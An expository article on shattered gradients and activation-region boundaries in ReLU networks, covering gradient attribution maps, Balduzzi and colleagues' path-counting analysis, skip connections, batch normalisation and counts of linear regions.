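# Shattered gradients and activation-region boundaries in ReLU networks

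## ReLU networks, their activation regions and gradient attributions

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden units apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU) function, max(0, z). The pre-activation z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. The unit outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units is a continuous, piecewise linear function. Its input space is divided into many small regions, and within each region the network is a single linear function plus a constant, however deep it is. The slope can change abruptly from one region to the next.

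These abrupt changes matter when the slope is used to explain what a network does. A common way to find out which pixels influenced an image classifier is to differentiate its score with respect to every pixel and draw the result as a picture. These pictures tend to look noisy, possibly because units switch on or off between nearly identical images, which makes the slope at one a poor guide to the network's behaviour at another. In deep networks, the gradients at different inputs can lose their correlation until they resemble white noise, which researchers call "shattered gradients". SmoothGrad produces cleaner pictures by averaging the slope over many slightly altered copies of the image, but it is less clear whether the averaging removes an artefact or hides something the network really does.

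### Activation regions and their boundaries

For a given input, each hidden unit is on if its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise. The list of these states is the activation pattern. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) define an activation region as the set of inputs that share one pattern, and prove that every such region is convex and therefore connected. The region boundary is the set of inputs at which some unit's pre-activation is exactly zero. The activation regions are the connected pieces that remain when this boundary is removed from the input space.

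*Dissecting Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives an example with two inputs and one hidden layer of three ReLUs. Each unit's pre-activation is zero along a straight line, and the unit is on to one side and off to the other. Three lines in general position cut the plane into seven regions, so one of the eight on/off patterns never occurs. With more than two inputs, the lines become hyperplanes.

A unit in the second hidden layer receives the first layer's outputs, which have a different slope in each first-layer region. Its boundary is therefore straight within each of those regions and bends where it crosses into another. Hanin and Rolnick call this boundary a "bent hyperplane" and show that, except for a negligible set of weights, it can bend only where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer.

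Papers use the term "linear region" inconsistently. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) uses it for what Hanin and Rolnick call an activation region, whereas Hanin and Rolnick use it for the pieces left after removing only the points where the gradient is discontinuous. The difference is usually small. If an entire layer is off for some range of inputs, several neighbouring activation regions can share one linear function, so the gradient does not change between them. Thus, although the gradient can jump only at activation-region boundaries, it need not jump at all of them. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for generic weights, most activation regions have their own gradients.

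### The affine form inside a region

The linear function inside a region can be written down explicitly. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, do so for any number of layers; two hidden layers are enough to see how it works. Let W₁, W₂ and W₃ be the weight matrices and b₁, b₂ and b₃ the constants of the successive layers. Applying a ReLU to a pre-activation is the same as multiplying it by 1 if it is positive and by 0 if it is not. Collect these multipliers, or gates, for each hidden layer in a diagonal matrix, D₁ for the first and D₂ for the second. The output is then

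f(x) = W₃ D₂ ( W₂ D₁ ( W₁x + b₁ ) + b₂ ) + b₃.

Inside one activation region no gate changes, so D₁ and D₂ are constant matrices. Multiplying out the brackets gives

f(x) = a·x + b, with a = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ and b = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ b₁ + W₃ D₂ b₂ + b₃.

For a single output, a is a list with one number per input feature, and it is the gradient of f. Every input in the region has exactly the same gradient, whether it lies in the middle of the region or almost on the edge. (Mathematicians call a linear function plus a constant "affine", hence the name of the form.)

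The region is convex because, with the gates fixed, each hidden unit's pre-activation is an affine function of the input. Requiring a pre-activation to keep its sign restricts the input to one side of a hyperplane, and the region is the intersection of these half-spaces, one for each hidden unit.

Hein and colleagues point out that the piecewise affine form covers convolutional layers, residual connections and pooling as well as fully connected layers. It also covers leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative pre-activations by a small number α instead of zero and therefore have gates of 1 and α. The form requires an output layer without a nonlinearity, so it describes a classifier's raw class scores, not the probabilities that a softmax function computes from them.

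Near a boundary where a single unit switches on, the network equals an affine function plus u·max(0, z), where z is the unit's pre-activation and u is the rate at which the network's output changes with the unit's output. When the input crosses the boundary, the gradient changes by u times the gradient of z. The output does not jump, because max(0, z) starts from zero. A unit that has just switched on therefore adds almost nothing to the output but changes the gradient by the full amount, so two inputs with nearly equal outputs can have quite different gradients.

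The gradient is generally undefined on the boundary. For all but exceptional weights, the boundary has zero volume, so an input drawn from a continuous distribution almost surely misses it. Software must still return a value there. When a convex function has no derivative at a point, PyTorch uses the subgradient of smallest norm, according to its documentation page *Autograd mechanics*. The subgradients of the ReLU at zero are the numbers from 0 to 1, so PyTorch uses 0. TensorFlow and JAX also use 0, according to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021).

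The probability-zero argument assumes exact arithmetic, and Bertoin and colleagues found that this assumption fails fairly often on computers. They drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, ran the MNIST handwritten digits through each, and checked whether setting the derivative at zero to 1 instead of 0 changed the gradient for any batch of images. It did for every set of weights at 16-bit precision, for 40% of them at 32 bits, and for none at 64 bits. The gradients changed because rounding had turned very small pre-activations into exact zeros. The study was about training, so it used gradients with respect to weights, but an exact zero also puts the input numerically on a region boundary. Affected batches were rare at 32 bits, however, and attribution maps can be noisy without them, because gradients differ between the two sides of a boundary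 regardless of what the software returns on it.

### From a gradient to an attribution map

An attribution assigns each input feature a score meant to express how much that feature matters to the output. The simplest candidate is the raw gradient, also called the vanilla gradient. An image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Differentiating the score of one class, say "gazelle", with respect to the image gives one number for each colour channel of each pixel. Arranged by pixel position, these numbers form a map, which *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) calls a sensitivity map. Others call it a saliency map or a pixel attribution map.

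Displaying the gradients as an image requires decisions about how to handle their signs and very large values. Smilkov and colleagues found that discarding the signs gave clearer images for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They suggest this is because the sign depends on context. Brightening the pixels of a ball should raise the "ball" score if the ball is white on a dark background and lower it if the ball is dark on a bright one. In MNIST the digits are always white, so a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class. A few pixels also have gradients far above the average, and without a cap on them (Smilkov and colleagues use the 99th percentile), the rest of the map can look almost black.

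With the cap in place, their map for a photograph of a gazelle is a scatter of light pixels, many in places that look random to a person. The map matches the animal's location only roughly. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that this alone does not show that the map is wrong, since the scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision even if a human viewer expects a tidy outline.

The appeal of the raw gradient comes from linear models. If f(x) = w·x, a feature's coefficient gives the change in output per unit change in that feature, whatever the starting point or the size of the change. Some methods multiply the coefficient by the feature's value to get the feature's contribution to the total, but this always assigns zero to a pixel with value zero, which is often a black one. At almost every input, a ReLU network's gradient is an exact coefficient vector of this kind, but it holds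 only within the current activation region and doesn't indicate how far away the region's edge is.

### A zigzag with a misleading gradient

A function of two inputs shows what can go wrong. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + r(x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1, where r is a zigzag that climbs from 0 to 0.02 with slope +2, falls back to 0 with slope −2, and repeats every 0.02. One hidden layer of ReLUs can compute it exactly:

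r(x₂) = 2 max(0, x₂) − 4 max(0, x₂ − 0.01) + 4 max(0, x₂ − 0.02) − 4 max(0, x₂ − 0.03) + …

and so on up to x₂ − 0.99, a hundred units in all. A hundred and first unit, max(0, x₁), carries x₁ through unchanged. The region boundaries inside the square are the lines x₂ = 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99, which cut it into a hundred thin strips.

The input (0.3, 0.505) lies in the strip where x₂ is between 0.50 and 0.51. The active units there add up to f = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, so the output is 0.31 and the gradient is (1, 2). Raising x₂ to 0.515 switches on one more unit, with a coefficient of −4, and the function in this new strip is f = x₁ − 2x₂ + 1.04. The output is still 0.31, but the gradient is now (1, −2).

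The gradient with respect to x₂ is twice the size of the gradient with respect to x₁ at both inputs, and at every other input off the boundary, so ranking by gradient size puts x₂ first. Yet moving x₂ anywhere in its range changes the output by at most 0.02, while moving x₁ from 0 to 1 changes it by 1, so a person would say that x₁ drives this function. The sign of the x₂ score, which is supposed to give the direction of its influence, also alternates from strip to strip.

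It would be too quick to conclude that the gradient is wrong. Start with x₂ at the bottom of a tooth, at 0.50, and x₁ at 0.2, and allow either input to move up to some fixed distance:

| Distance allowed | Largest change in output from moving x₁ | Largest change in output from moving x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

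For a step of 0.01, the ranking by gradient is correct, and x₂ has twice the effect. For steps larger than 0.02 the ranking is wrong, and the error grows with the step size. Even for a step of 0.01, whether the ranking is correct depends on the starting point. From x₂ = 0.505, halfway up a tooth, a step of 0.01 in either direction leaves the output unchanged.

The two rankings therefore describe how the network responds to changes of different sizes, and an attribution is incomplete until its user has decided which size matters. The raw gradient corresponds to the limit of vanishingly small changes. Small changes matter to researchers who construct adversarial examples (images altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier err), and these researchers have exploited the same few pixels whose outsized gradients Smilkov and colleagues cap. Someone who asks why a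 network classified a photograph as a gazelle probably has larger changes in mind, such as the absence of the horns.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) formalize this choice in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. They consider attribution methods that meet two conditions. First, the attribution of a sum of models must be the (suitably weighted) sum of their attributions. Second, if a sequence of models converges uniformly to a model, meaning that the largest difference between their outputs shrinks to zero, the attributions must converge to that model's attribution. They show that every score from such a method is a weighted total of the network's outputs over the input space, so choosing a method amounts to choosing the weights.

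The raw gradient fails the second condition, as the zigzag shows. Repeatedly halving both the height and the period of the teeth brings f arbitrarily close to the function x₁. But the slopes remain +2 and −2, so the score of x₂ does not converge to zero, which is its score for x₁ alone. Whether this disqualifies the raw gradient depends on whether one thinks tiny teeth should affect the score. The theorem does not settle this, because it leaves the choice of weights open.

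### Saturation and the adversarial use of the term

Saturation is a separate defect of gradients, in which a feature has a strong overall effect on the output but a small derivative at the input in question. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give it as a reason to distrust first-order attributions in language models, because the partial derivative can be exactly zero even when a finite change in the same direction changes the output. A ReLU example is g(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5), which rises to 0.5 and then stays flat. At x = 0.8 the gradient is zero, but lowering x to 0 reduces the output from 0.5 to 0. The gradients at nearby inputs are also zero, so averaging over a close neighbourhood doesn't help, unlike in the zigzag, where the gradient is too large and inconsistent with those nearby. A network can have both defects, and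 a method that addresses one may do little for the other.

In the literature on adversarial examples, "shattered gradients" has a second meaning. It describes a defence that, by design or by accident, makes a model's gradients non-existent or incorrect, for instance by inserting a step that has no useful derivative. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, but the model may be as easy to fool as before by other means. In the sense used here, the gradients are the correct derivatives of an ordinary network. Their instability also differs from the kind that makes adversarial examples possible, a distinction that *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) draws for its own notion of stability. An adversarial example changes the network's prediction, whereas in the zigzag two neighbouring inputs have the same output but different gradients.

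## Mathematical analysis of gradients in randomly initialised deep networks

The zigzag's gradient flips at every boundary only if its weights are chosen precisely, but deep networks with random weights can behave in much the same way. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that as such a network gets deeper, its gradients at two different inputs become less correlated, until one gradient doesn't help predict the other.

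Balduzzi and colleagues were studying how to train networks rather than how to explain them. Very deep networks were once hard to train because gradients shrank towards zero or blew up as they passed back through the layers. By 2017, researchers had largely solved this by carefully choosing the variance of the initial weights and by using batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each unit's signal to have mean zero and variance one over a batch of inputs. Yet residual networks (resnets), which have skip connections that add a layer's input to its output, still performed much better than other networks of the same depth. Balduzzi and colleagues asked what problem the skip connections were solving, and concluded that it was shattered gradients.

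### A network with one input

Gradients of real networks have thousands of components and are hard to plot. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore built a network that maps one number to one number, with random weights and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. If the units were purely linear, the plot of the derivative would be a horizontal line.

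With a single hidden layer, unit i computes max(0, x − bᵢ), and the output adds up these values with random weights wᵢ. A unit is on once x exceeds its threshold bᵢ, and from then on it contributes wᵢ to the slope:

f′(x) = the sum of wᵢ over all units with bᵢ < x.

As x moves from left to right, the units switch on one after another, and each adds its own random weight to the slope. The slope is therefore a running sum of independent random numbers, or a random walk. If the weights have variance 1/N, where N is the number of units, then by Donsker's theorem the walk converges to Brownian motion, a jagged but continuous random path, as N grows. In the proof, position is the fraction of units that are on instead of x, because the thresholds are normally distributed and cluster around zero.

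This gradient can jump in 200 places and still be fairly predictable, because the slopes at two inputs share the weights of every unit that is on at both. If 100 units are on at one input, and the same 100 plus 10 more are on at another, the slopes have 100 terms in common and their correlation is √(100/110), or about 0.95. With 50 units on at one input and all 200 on at the other, the correlation is still 0.5. Whether a gradient remains useful a short distance away therefore depends partly on how large each jump is compared with the slope that has already built up.

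At 24 layers the plot instead resembles white noise, in which the value at each point is independent of all the others. Balduzzi and colleagues computed the autocorrelation function, which gives the correlation between gradients a certain number of grid points apart, and averaged it over 20 runs. For shallow networks it resembled that of Brownian motion, and with more layers it quickly approached that of white noise. The autocorrelation function of a 50-layer resnet fell between the two, while that of a 50-layer network without skip connections was indistinguishable from that of white noise.

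The resemblance to white noise cannot hold at every scale, since inputs in the same activation region have the same gradient. Neighbouring grid points are about 0.016 apart, or 0.4% of the interval, and the plot shows that a step of this size is enough to lose the correlation between gradients in this 24-layer network.

### Deriving the loss of correlation by counting paths

The gradient is a product of matrices (W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ for two hidden layers), which expands into a sum over paths. Each path starts at one input feature and passes through one unit in each layer. It contributes the product of the weights along it if all its units are active, and zero otherwise.

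Suppose a network has L layers of N units each, with independent weights of mean zero and variance 2/N, a standard choice for ReLU networks. For convenience, Balduzzi and colleagues differentiate the sum of the last layer's outputs with respect to a single input feature. That feature has N^L paths to the last layer.

Each path's weight is a product of L independent random numbers, so its mean is zero and its variance is (2/N)^L. Two different paths are uncorrelated, even if they overlap almost everywhere. At least one weight belongs to only one of them, and since that weight averages to zero independently of the rest, so does the product of the two path weights. When one multiplies the gradients at two inputs and takes the average over random weights, every cross-term between different paths therefore vanishes. What remains is

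covariance = (number of paths that are on for both inputs) × (2/N)^L.

The rest is counting. Balduzzi and colleagues call two inputs "typical" if, in every layer, half the units are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, as would happen if each unit flipped a fair coin for each input. Then (N/2)^L paths are on for one input and (N/4)^L for both, which gives

variance = (N/2)^L × (2/N)^L = 1,

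covariance = (N/4)^L × (2/N)^L = 1/2^L.

Because the variance is 1, the covariance is also the correlation. Each additional layer halves it.

In a network with ten layers of 200 units, if 100 units in each layer are on for the first input, then 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, paths are on. Each path has variance (1/100)¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so the total variance is 1. If only 50 units per layer are on for both inputs, they share about 9.8 × 10¹⁶ paths, and the correlation is 1/1024, or roughly 0.001. The inputs share half of their active units in each layer, but a path is shared only if its units in all ten layers are on for both inputs. At 24 layers the correlation is about 0.00000006.

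The variance result was already known and is the reason for choosing 2/N. Together, the two results show that shattering is separate from vanishing or exploding gradients. The gradient at each input keeps its normal size but loses its correlation with the gradients at other inputs.

The same count applies to training, although training uses derivatives with respect to weights. By the chain rule, the derivative for a weight contains the derivative of the output with respect to a unit in the middle of the network, and that unit is an input to the layers after it. If this derivative behaves like white noise, whether the unit raises or lowers the output varies erratically from one input to the next. Methods such as momentum, which rely on gradients being similar at nearby points, work poorly as a result.

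The derivation simplifies the problem by treating the on/off patterns as fixed while averaging over the weights, whereas in a network the weights determine the patterns. It also covers only fully connected networks with layers of equal width. Balduzzi and colleagues say that the exact values depend on their set-up but that the broad rates, such as exponential decay without skip connections, do not.

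### Batch normalisation and the share of common units

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the assumption that a quarter of the units are on for both inputs, using 100 random networks with 100 units per layer. With batch normalisation, the proportion was a quarter on average. Without it, the proportion rose with depth. Units were still on for half of the inputs on average, but by layer 50 each unit was either on for every input or off for every input.

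The path count extends to this case. If a fraction c of the units that are on for one input are also on for the other, the covariance is (cN/2)^L × (2/N)^L = c^L. Typical inputs have c = 1/2. When units are permanently on or off, c is close to 1 in the upper layers, so those layers hardly reduce the correlation.

The gradients of a deep network without batch normalisation or skip connections therefore shatter less than the theorem suggests. *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry* (2018) also notes that "typical" inputs are common in networks with batch normalisation but not in those without it. However, the unnormalised network makes less use of its nonlinearities, because a unit that is always on acts as a linear unit and one that is always off contributes nothing. According to *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017), the output of a very deep random network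 of this kind shares little information with its input. Batch normalisation makes units switch on and off across inputs, which restores the nonlinearity but also shatters the gradients if the network has no skip connections.

The 24-layer network in the white-noise plot used mean-centring, which is half of what batch normalisation does. The plot is therefore evidence about networks with centred signals, and a 24-layer network without centring might well produce a smoother plot.

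### Skip connections

For the analysis, Balduzzi and colleagues use a stripped-down resnet in which each layer computes

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + W max(0, xₗ₋₁).

At each layer, a path can now either pass through a unit or skip the layer. The skip is open for every input, so it contributes 1 to both the variance and the covariance. The route through the units contributes 1 to the variance and 1/2 to the covariance, as before. Over L layers, this gives a variance of (1 + 1)^L, a covariance of (1 + 1/2)^L and a correlation of (3/4)^L.

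Skip connections alone therefore slow the decay of the correlation, but it remains exponential. At ten layers the correlation is 0.056, compared with 0.001 without them. The variance also doubles with every layer. Multiplying each layer's output by 1/√2 keeps the variance at 1 but leaves the correlation at (3/4)^L.

Batch normalisation greatly slows the loss of correlation in a resnet. Each layer of a normalised resnet adds one unit of variance, so after l layers the signal has variance l. Batch normalisation divides the signal by √l before it enters the next layer's units, while the skip connection passes it on at full size. The new layer therefore contributes only 1/l as much variance as the skip connection, so it multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/l and the covariance by 1 + 1/(2l). The variance factors multiply to exactly L (2 × 3/2 × 4/3 and so on), and the covariance factors to about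 √L. The correlation then falls roughly as 1/√L, far more slowly than any exponential, because each later layer changes the signal by a smaller proportion.

Some resnets also multiply the output of each layer's units by a small constant β before adding it to the skip connection. Researchers had introduced this to stabilise training, with values between 0.1 and 0.3. The variance is then β²(L − 1) + 1, and the correlation is about 1/(β√L). For a 100-layer resnet Balduzzi and colleagues give a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. The first value does not follow from the short formula, which would give 1.0, because the formula is accurate only when β²L is large. It follows from multiplying out the exact factors, as do the last two columns of this table:

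| Layers | No skip connections | Skip connections, no batch normalisation | Both, β = 1 | Both, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| 50 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 100 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | 0.11 | 0.71 |

Batch normalisation thus has opposite effects in networks with and without skip connections. Without skip connections, it causes the low overlap between inputs that shatters the gradient. With them, it also shrinks each layer's contribution relative to the skip connection, and this second effect is stronger.

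A network can keep its gradients correlated by being nearly linear, so a high correlation does not by itself show that the network computes anything interesting. This is easiest to see in highway networks, which are related to resnets but mix the skipped signal and the layer's output in adjustable proportions. Balduzzi and colleagues analyse a version with fixed proportions. If each of the L layers supplies a share 1/L of the variance and the skip connection supplies the rest, the correlation is (1 − 1/(2L))^L. This approaches 1/√e, about 0.61, as L grows, but each layer then does almost nothing.

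### Experiments on CIFAR-10

The theorems cover fully connected networks, so Balduzzi and colleagues also looked at convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images. They compared networks of 2, 4, 10, 24 and 50 layers with and without skip connections, all with batch normalisation. For a batch of 256 random images, they computed the covariances between the gradients at different images and grouped the images by how similar their gradients were in the two-layer networks. The groups were visible in the covariances of both two-layer networks. Without skip connections, they quickly disappeared with depth, but they were still apparent in the 50-layer resnet (with β = 0.1).

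Balduzzi and colleagues measured how closely the gradients with respect to the input resemble white noise, using the gradients' effective rank. They put the gradient for each image in a column of a matrix Δ and divided the sum of its squared entries by the square of its largest singular value. The result is 1 if all the gradients are identical, and equals the number of images if they are equally long and mutually perpendicular. They then divided this by the effective rank of a matrix of the same size made of independent Gaussian noise, so that higher values mean whiter gradients, and averaged over 30 batches. This relative effective rank grew much faster with depth in the networks without skip connections than in the resnets, where a smaller β slowed its growth, as the theorem predicts.

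The average gradient over a batch also shrank with depth relative to the spread of the individual gradients, again mostly in the networks without skip connections. This is what happens when one averages noise, and it gives a direct reason why shattering should slow training, because the individual gradients no longer point in a common direction.

These results support the theorems' conclusion about depth in a more realistic architecture. However, the images in a batch are unrelated photographs, so the experiment does not measure how the gradient changes between an image and a slightly altered copy of it. Balduzzi and colleagues do not describe training these networks, so the weights were presumably random here too.

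### The "looks linear" initialisation

If shattering is what makes deep networks hard to train, a network that starts out unshattered should train well even without skip connections. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this with an initialisation that makes a ReLU network look linear. Each unit comes as a pair, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the next layer starts with weights W for the first member of each pair and −W for the second. Since max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x, the layer computes

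W max(0, x) − W max(0, −x) = Wx,

which is linear. Training then changes the two sets of weights separately, and the network gradually becomes nonlinear.

At initialisation, this network has region boundaries wherever any x is zero, like any other ReLU network. But whenever one member of a pair switches off, the other switches on and supplies exactly the slope that was lost, so the gradient does not jump at any boundary. This is an extreme case of neighbouring activation regions sharing one linear function.

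The test used thin convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with up to 198 layers and averaged ten trained models per point. Ordinary ReLU networks got steadily worse with depth, and at 198 layers they did worse than a linear baseline, which had 40% accuracy. Networks with the same paired units but ordinary initial weights also got steadily worse. Networks with the looks-linear initialisation were about as accurate as a resnet. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that shattering is a large part of why very deep networks are difficult to train.

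The looks-linear networks also started with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of the signals they multiply, while the other networks started with ordinary random ones. Earlier work had shown that orthogonal weights alone allow linear networks of any depth to train, so they may account for some of the improvement. Balduzzi and colleagues report accuracy after training but not gradients, so we can't tell from the experiment how shattered the successful networks' gradients were by the end.

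### How much carries over to attribution maps

The theorems are about untrained networks, but the classifiers people want to explain are trained. Balduzzi and colleagues say that shattering "should decrease during training", and they call its effect on training an important open problem. The derivation can't predict what happens during training, because its key step relies on independent weights to make different paths uncorrelated, and training makes the weights depend on one another. The contributions of different paths could then reinforce each other across inputs and restore the correlation between gradients at different inputs, but the size of this effect has to be measured.

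The choice of inputs is also different. The theorem compares two typical data points, such as two unrelated photographs, and uncorrelated gradients between these are not much of a problem for an explanation. It is a serious problem if the gradient changes completely between a photograph and an almost identical copy, but the activation patterns of such a pair overlap by much more than half. The formula c^L roughly predicts the correlation in that case. If 99% of the active units stay on in every layer, the correlation is 0.90 after 10 layers and 0.61 after 50. If 90% stay on, it is 0.35 after 10 layers and 0.005 after 50. Depth can therefore turn a modest change of pattern into a large change of gradient, but the size of the effect depends on how quickly the overlap falls as the input moves, which the theorem does not address. Only the grid experiment tests nearby inputs, and it has a single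 input dimension.

The noise in the theorem is different from the noise in an attribution map. In the theorem, gradients resemble white noise when one compares the same component at different inputs. An attribution map looks noisy when neighbouring pixels of a single gradient have unrelated values. One can occur without the other. For example, a deep linear network with random weights has the same gradient at every input, so its gradient isn't shattered, but its map would still be a meaningless scatter of pixels because the weights are random. Shattering would explain why a map changes erratically when the image changes slightly, but it does not by itself explain why the map is speckled.

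### How explanation researchers adopted the term

The term reached explanation research within months. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) warned in their tutorial *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, which went online in October 2017, that gradient-based explanations of deep ReLU networks are subject to "the problem of shattered gradients", and cited Balduzzi and colleagues. In the same passage of the June preprint, they had mentioned only "derivative noise", a more general complaint about complex models.

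The meaning of "shattered gradients" has shifted slightly since the term was introduced. Montavon and colleagues attribute the problem to the number of linear regions, which tends to grow very quickly with depth and so makes the gradient strongly discontinuous. Balduzzi and colleagues also mention this growth, but their theorem is about gradient correlation, which the number of regions does not determine. For example, a wide network with one hidden layer has many regions but a well-correlated gradient, and the looks-linear network has many regions but its gradient does not jump between them.

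Montavon and colleagues supplied an illustration that the original paper lacked, using a trained network and closely related inputs. They slowly moved a handwritten "2" from left to right across the input of a convolutional network trained on MNIST, and tracked both the score for "2" and the relevance of each quarter of the image. The score varied continuously, while relevance based on squared gradients swung strongly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it at each unit among that unit's inputs, gave continuous results. Montavon and both colleagues had helped to develop LRP, and squaring the gradients exaggerates their swings. More importantly, a test with one digit and one network cannot show that depth is responsible. The same tutorial includes a tiny network whose gradient jumps because of the function it computes, not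 because of depth. The network outputs the larger of two inputs, so its gradient is (1, 0) when the first is larger and (0, 1) when the second is.

In a later review, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) no longer restrict shattering to untrained networks. They describe it as an effect of the high depth of recent networks, in which the gradient "locally resembles white noise". Their example applies the image classifier VGG-16 to consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changes much more quickly from frame to frame than the score itself. They infer that an explanation based on the gradient would inherit this noise, and present SmoothGrad as a remedy. The example is good evidence that a trained classifier's gradient can be unstable between similar images, but it does not establish that the gradient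 is close to white noise or that the mechanism in the theorem caused the instability.

Some papers are more cautious about linking shattered gradients to noise in attribution maps. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) says only that scattered pixels in these maps "may indeed reflect the true behavior of the gradients", and names shattering as the reason. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) objects that researchers had built many attribution methods on the unproven claim that gradient discontinuity or saturation causes the noise. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) nevertheless repeat the general claim in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, writing that earlier work has quantified gradient noise as increasing with depth. They do not distinguish trained from untrained networks.

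Some later work has measured correlations during or after training, though not quite the ones an explanation needs. *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) reports cosine similarities between pairs of gradients at the end of training for networks of different depths. It studies "gradient confusion", which occurs when different training examples pull the weights in conflicting directions. Skip connections or batch normalisation alone made deeper networks easier to train, but confusion still rose with depth. Only the two together kept it fairly low in very deep networks. The resnet theorem singles out the same combination, which suggests that part of what the theorem describes persists after initialisation. But the paper measures gradients of the training loss with respect to the weights, and conflicting gradients are not the same as uncorrelated ones.

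*Is Batch Norm unique?* (2020) measured the correlation between a 26-layer resnet's final-layer signals for similar batches of images during its first 2,000 training steps on CIFAR-10. The correlation rose early in training and later fell. This is a reason to doubt that shattering simply fades as training proceeds, but the evidence is indirect because the study measured signals rather than gradients. Neither study compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a slightly altered copy of it.

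## How large activation regions are and what a gradient inside one can tell

Whether the gradient at an image describes a slightly altered copy depends on how many region boundaries lie between the two and how much the gradient changes at each. Both matter equally, but theorists have mostly studied the number of boundaries.

### The jump at a boundary

When an input crosses a boundary where only hidden unit k switches on, the gradient of the output f changes, as the first section showed, by

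jump = (∂f/∂hₖ) ∇zₖ,

where zₖ is the unit's pre-activation and hₖ = max(0, zₖ) its output. When the unit switches off, the gradient changes by the negative of this. The two factors depend only on the gates of other units, so they are the same on both sides of the boundary. Since ∇zₖ is perpendicular to the boundary, only the slope across the boundary changes.

If no open path leads from unit k to the output, ∂f/∂hₖ is zero and the gradient does not jump. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that, for random weights, with probability 1 this is the only exception.

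Now move from an input x in a fixed direction v. At each crossing, the slope along the line changes by s = (∂f/∂hₖ) |∇zₖ·v|, whether the unit switches on or off. Adding up these changes gives the output at distance t:

f(x + tv) = f(x) + t ∇f(x)·v + the sum of sᵢ (t − tᵢ) over all crossings,

where tᵢ is the distance of the i-th crossing. The first two terms are what the raw gradient predicts, and the sum is its error. A long list of crossings does little harm if the sᵢ are small compared with the slope.

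Compare the zigzag r from the first section with the curve

g(x) = 0.01 × [max(0, x) + max(0, x − 0.01) + … + max(0, x − 0.99)],

which stays close to x²/2. Both use a hundred units and have boundaries at 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99.

| Moving from 0.505 to 0.605 | Zigzag r | Curve g |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries crossed | 10 | 10 |
| Change of slope at each | 4, alternately down and up | 0.01, always up |
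| Change in output predicted by the gradient | 0.2 | 0.051 |
| Actual change in output | 0 | 0.056 |

Counting regions cannot distinguish g from r, even though the gradient of g is still about 90% right after ten crossings and the gradient of r is useless after one or two.

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) describe two measurements along a path: the number of units that switch, and the total size of the gradient changes, which measures curvature. They used the first, partly because the second takes much more computation. Their results, like Hanin and Rolnick's, therefore show where the boundaries are but not how much the gradient changes across them.

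### How many regions a network has

The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Montufar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) explain why in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. Layers can map different pieces of the input space onto the same values, so whatever pattern the later layers compute is repeated on every piece.

A sawtooth shows the effect with one input. The function 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. If its output is fed into a second copy, that copy's input goes from 0 to 1 and back, which produces two teeth. A third copy makes four. Hanin and Rolnick cite a construction of this type by Matus Telgarsky that produces 2ⁿ teeth with 3n + 4 units, so 22 units are enough for 64 teeth. The single-hidden-layer zigzag needed a hundred units for 50. Each copy also doubles the steepness, so the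 jumps in the gradient become larger as well as more numerous.

Such networks are fragile. When Hanin and Rolnick added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the weights and constants of a sawtooth network, most of its linear pieces disappeared. They therefore asked how many regions a network with random weights and constants has on average.

With one input, the argument is short. Plot a unit's weighted input, before adding its constant, as a function of x. The unit has a boundary wherever this graph crosses a horizontal line whose height the constant determines. Many crossings require a graph that swings back and forth across that height. If the slope of the graph has an average size of at most C, and the probability density of the constant never exceeds B, the expected number of crossings is at most B × C per unit of length. Adding this up over N units gives

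expected number of regions on an interval of length ℓ ≤ 1 + N × B × C × ℓ.

The bound is proportional to the number of units, however they are arranged in layers. A network can exceed it by a large factor only if its slopes are very steep or its constants are tuned to fall within a narrow range of oscillation. Neither is likely with ordinary random weights, and Hanin and Rolnick think both are hard to learn by gradient descent.

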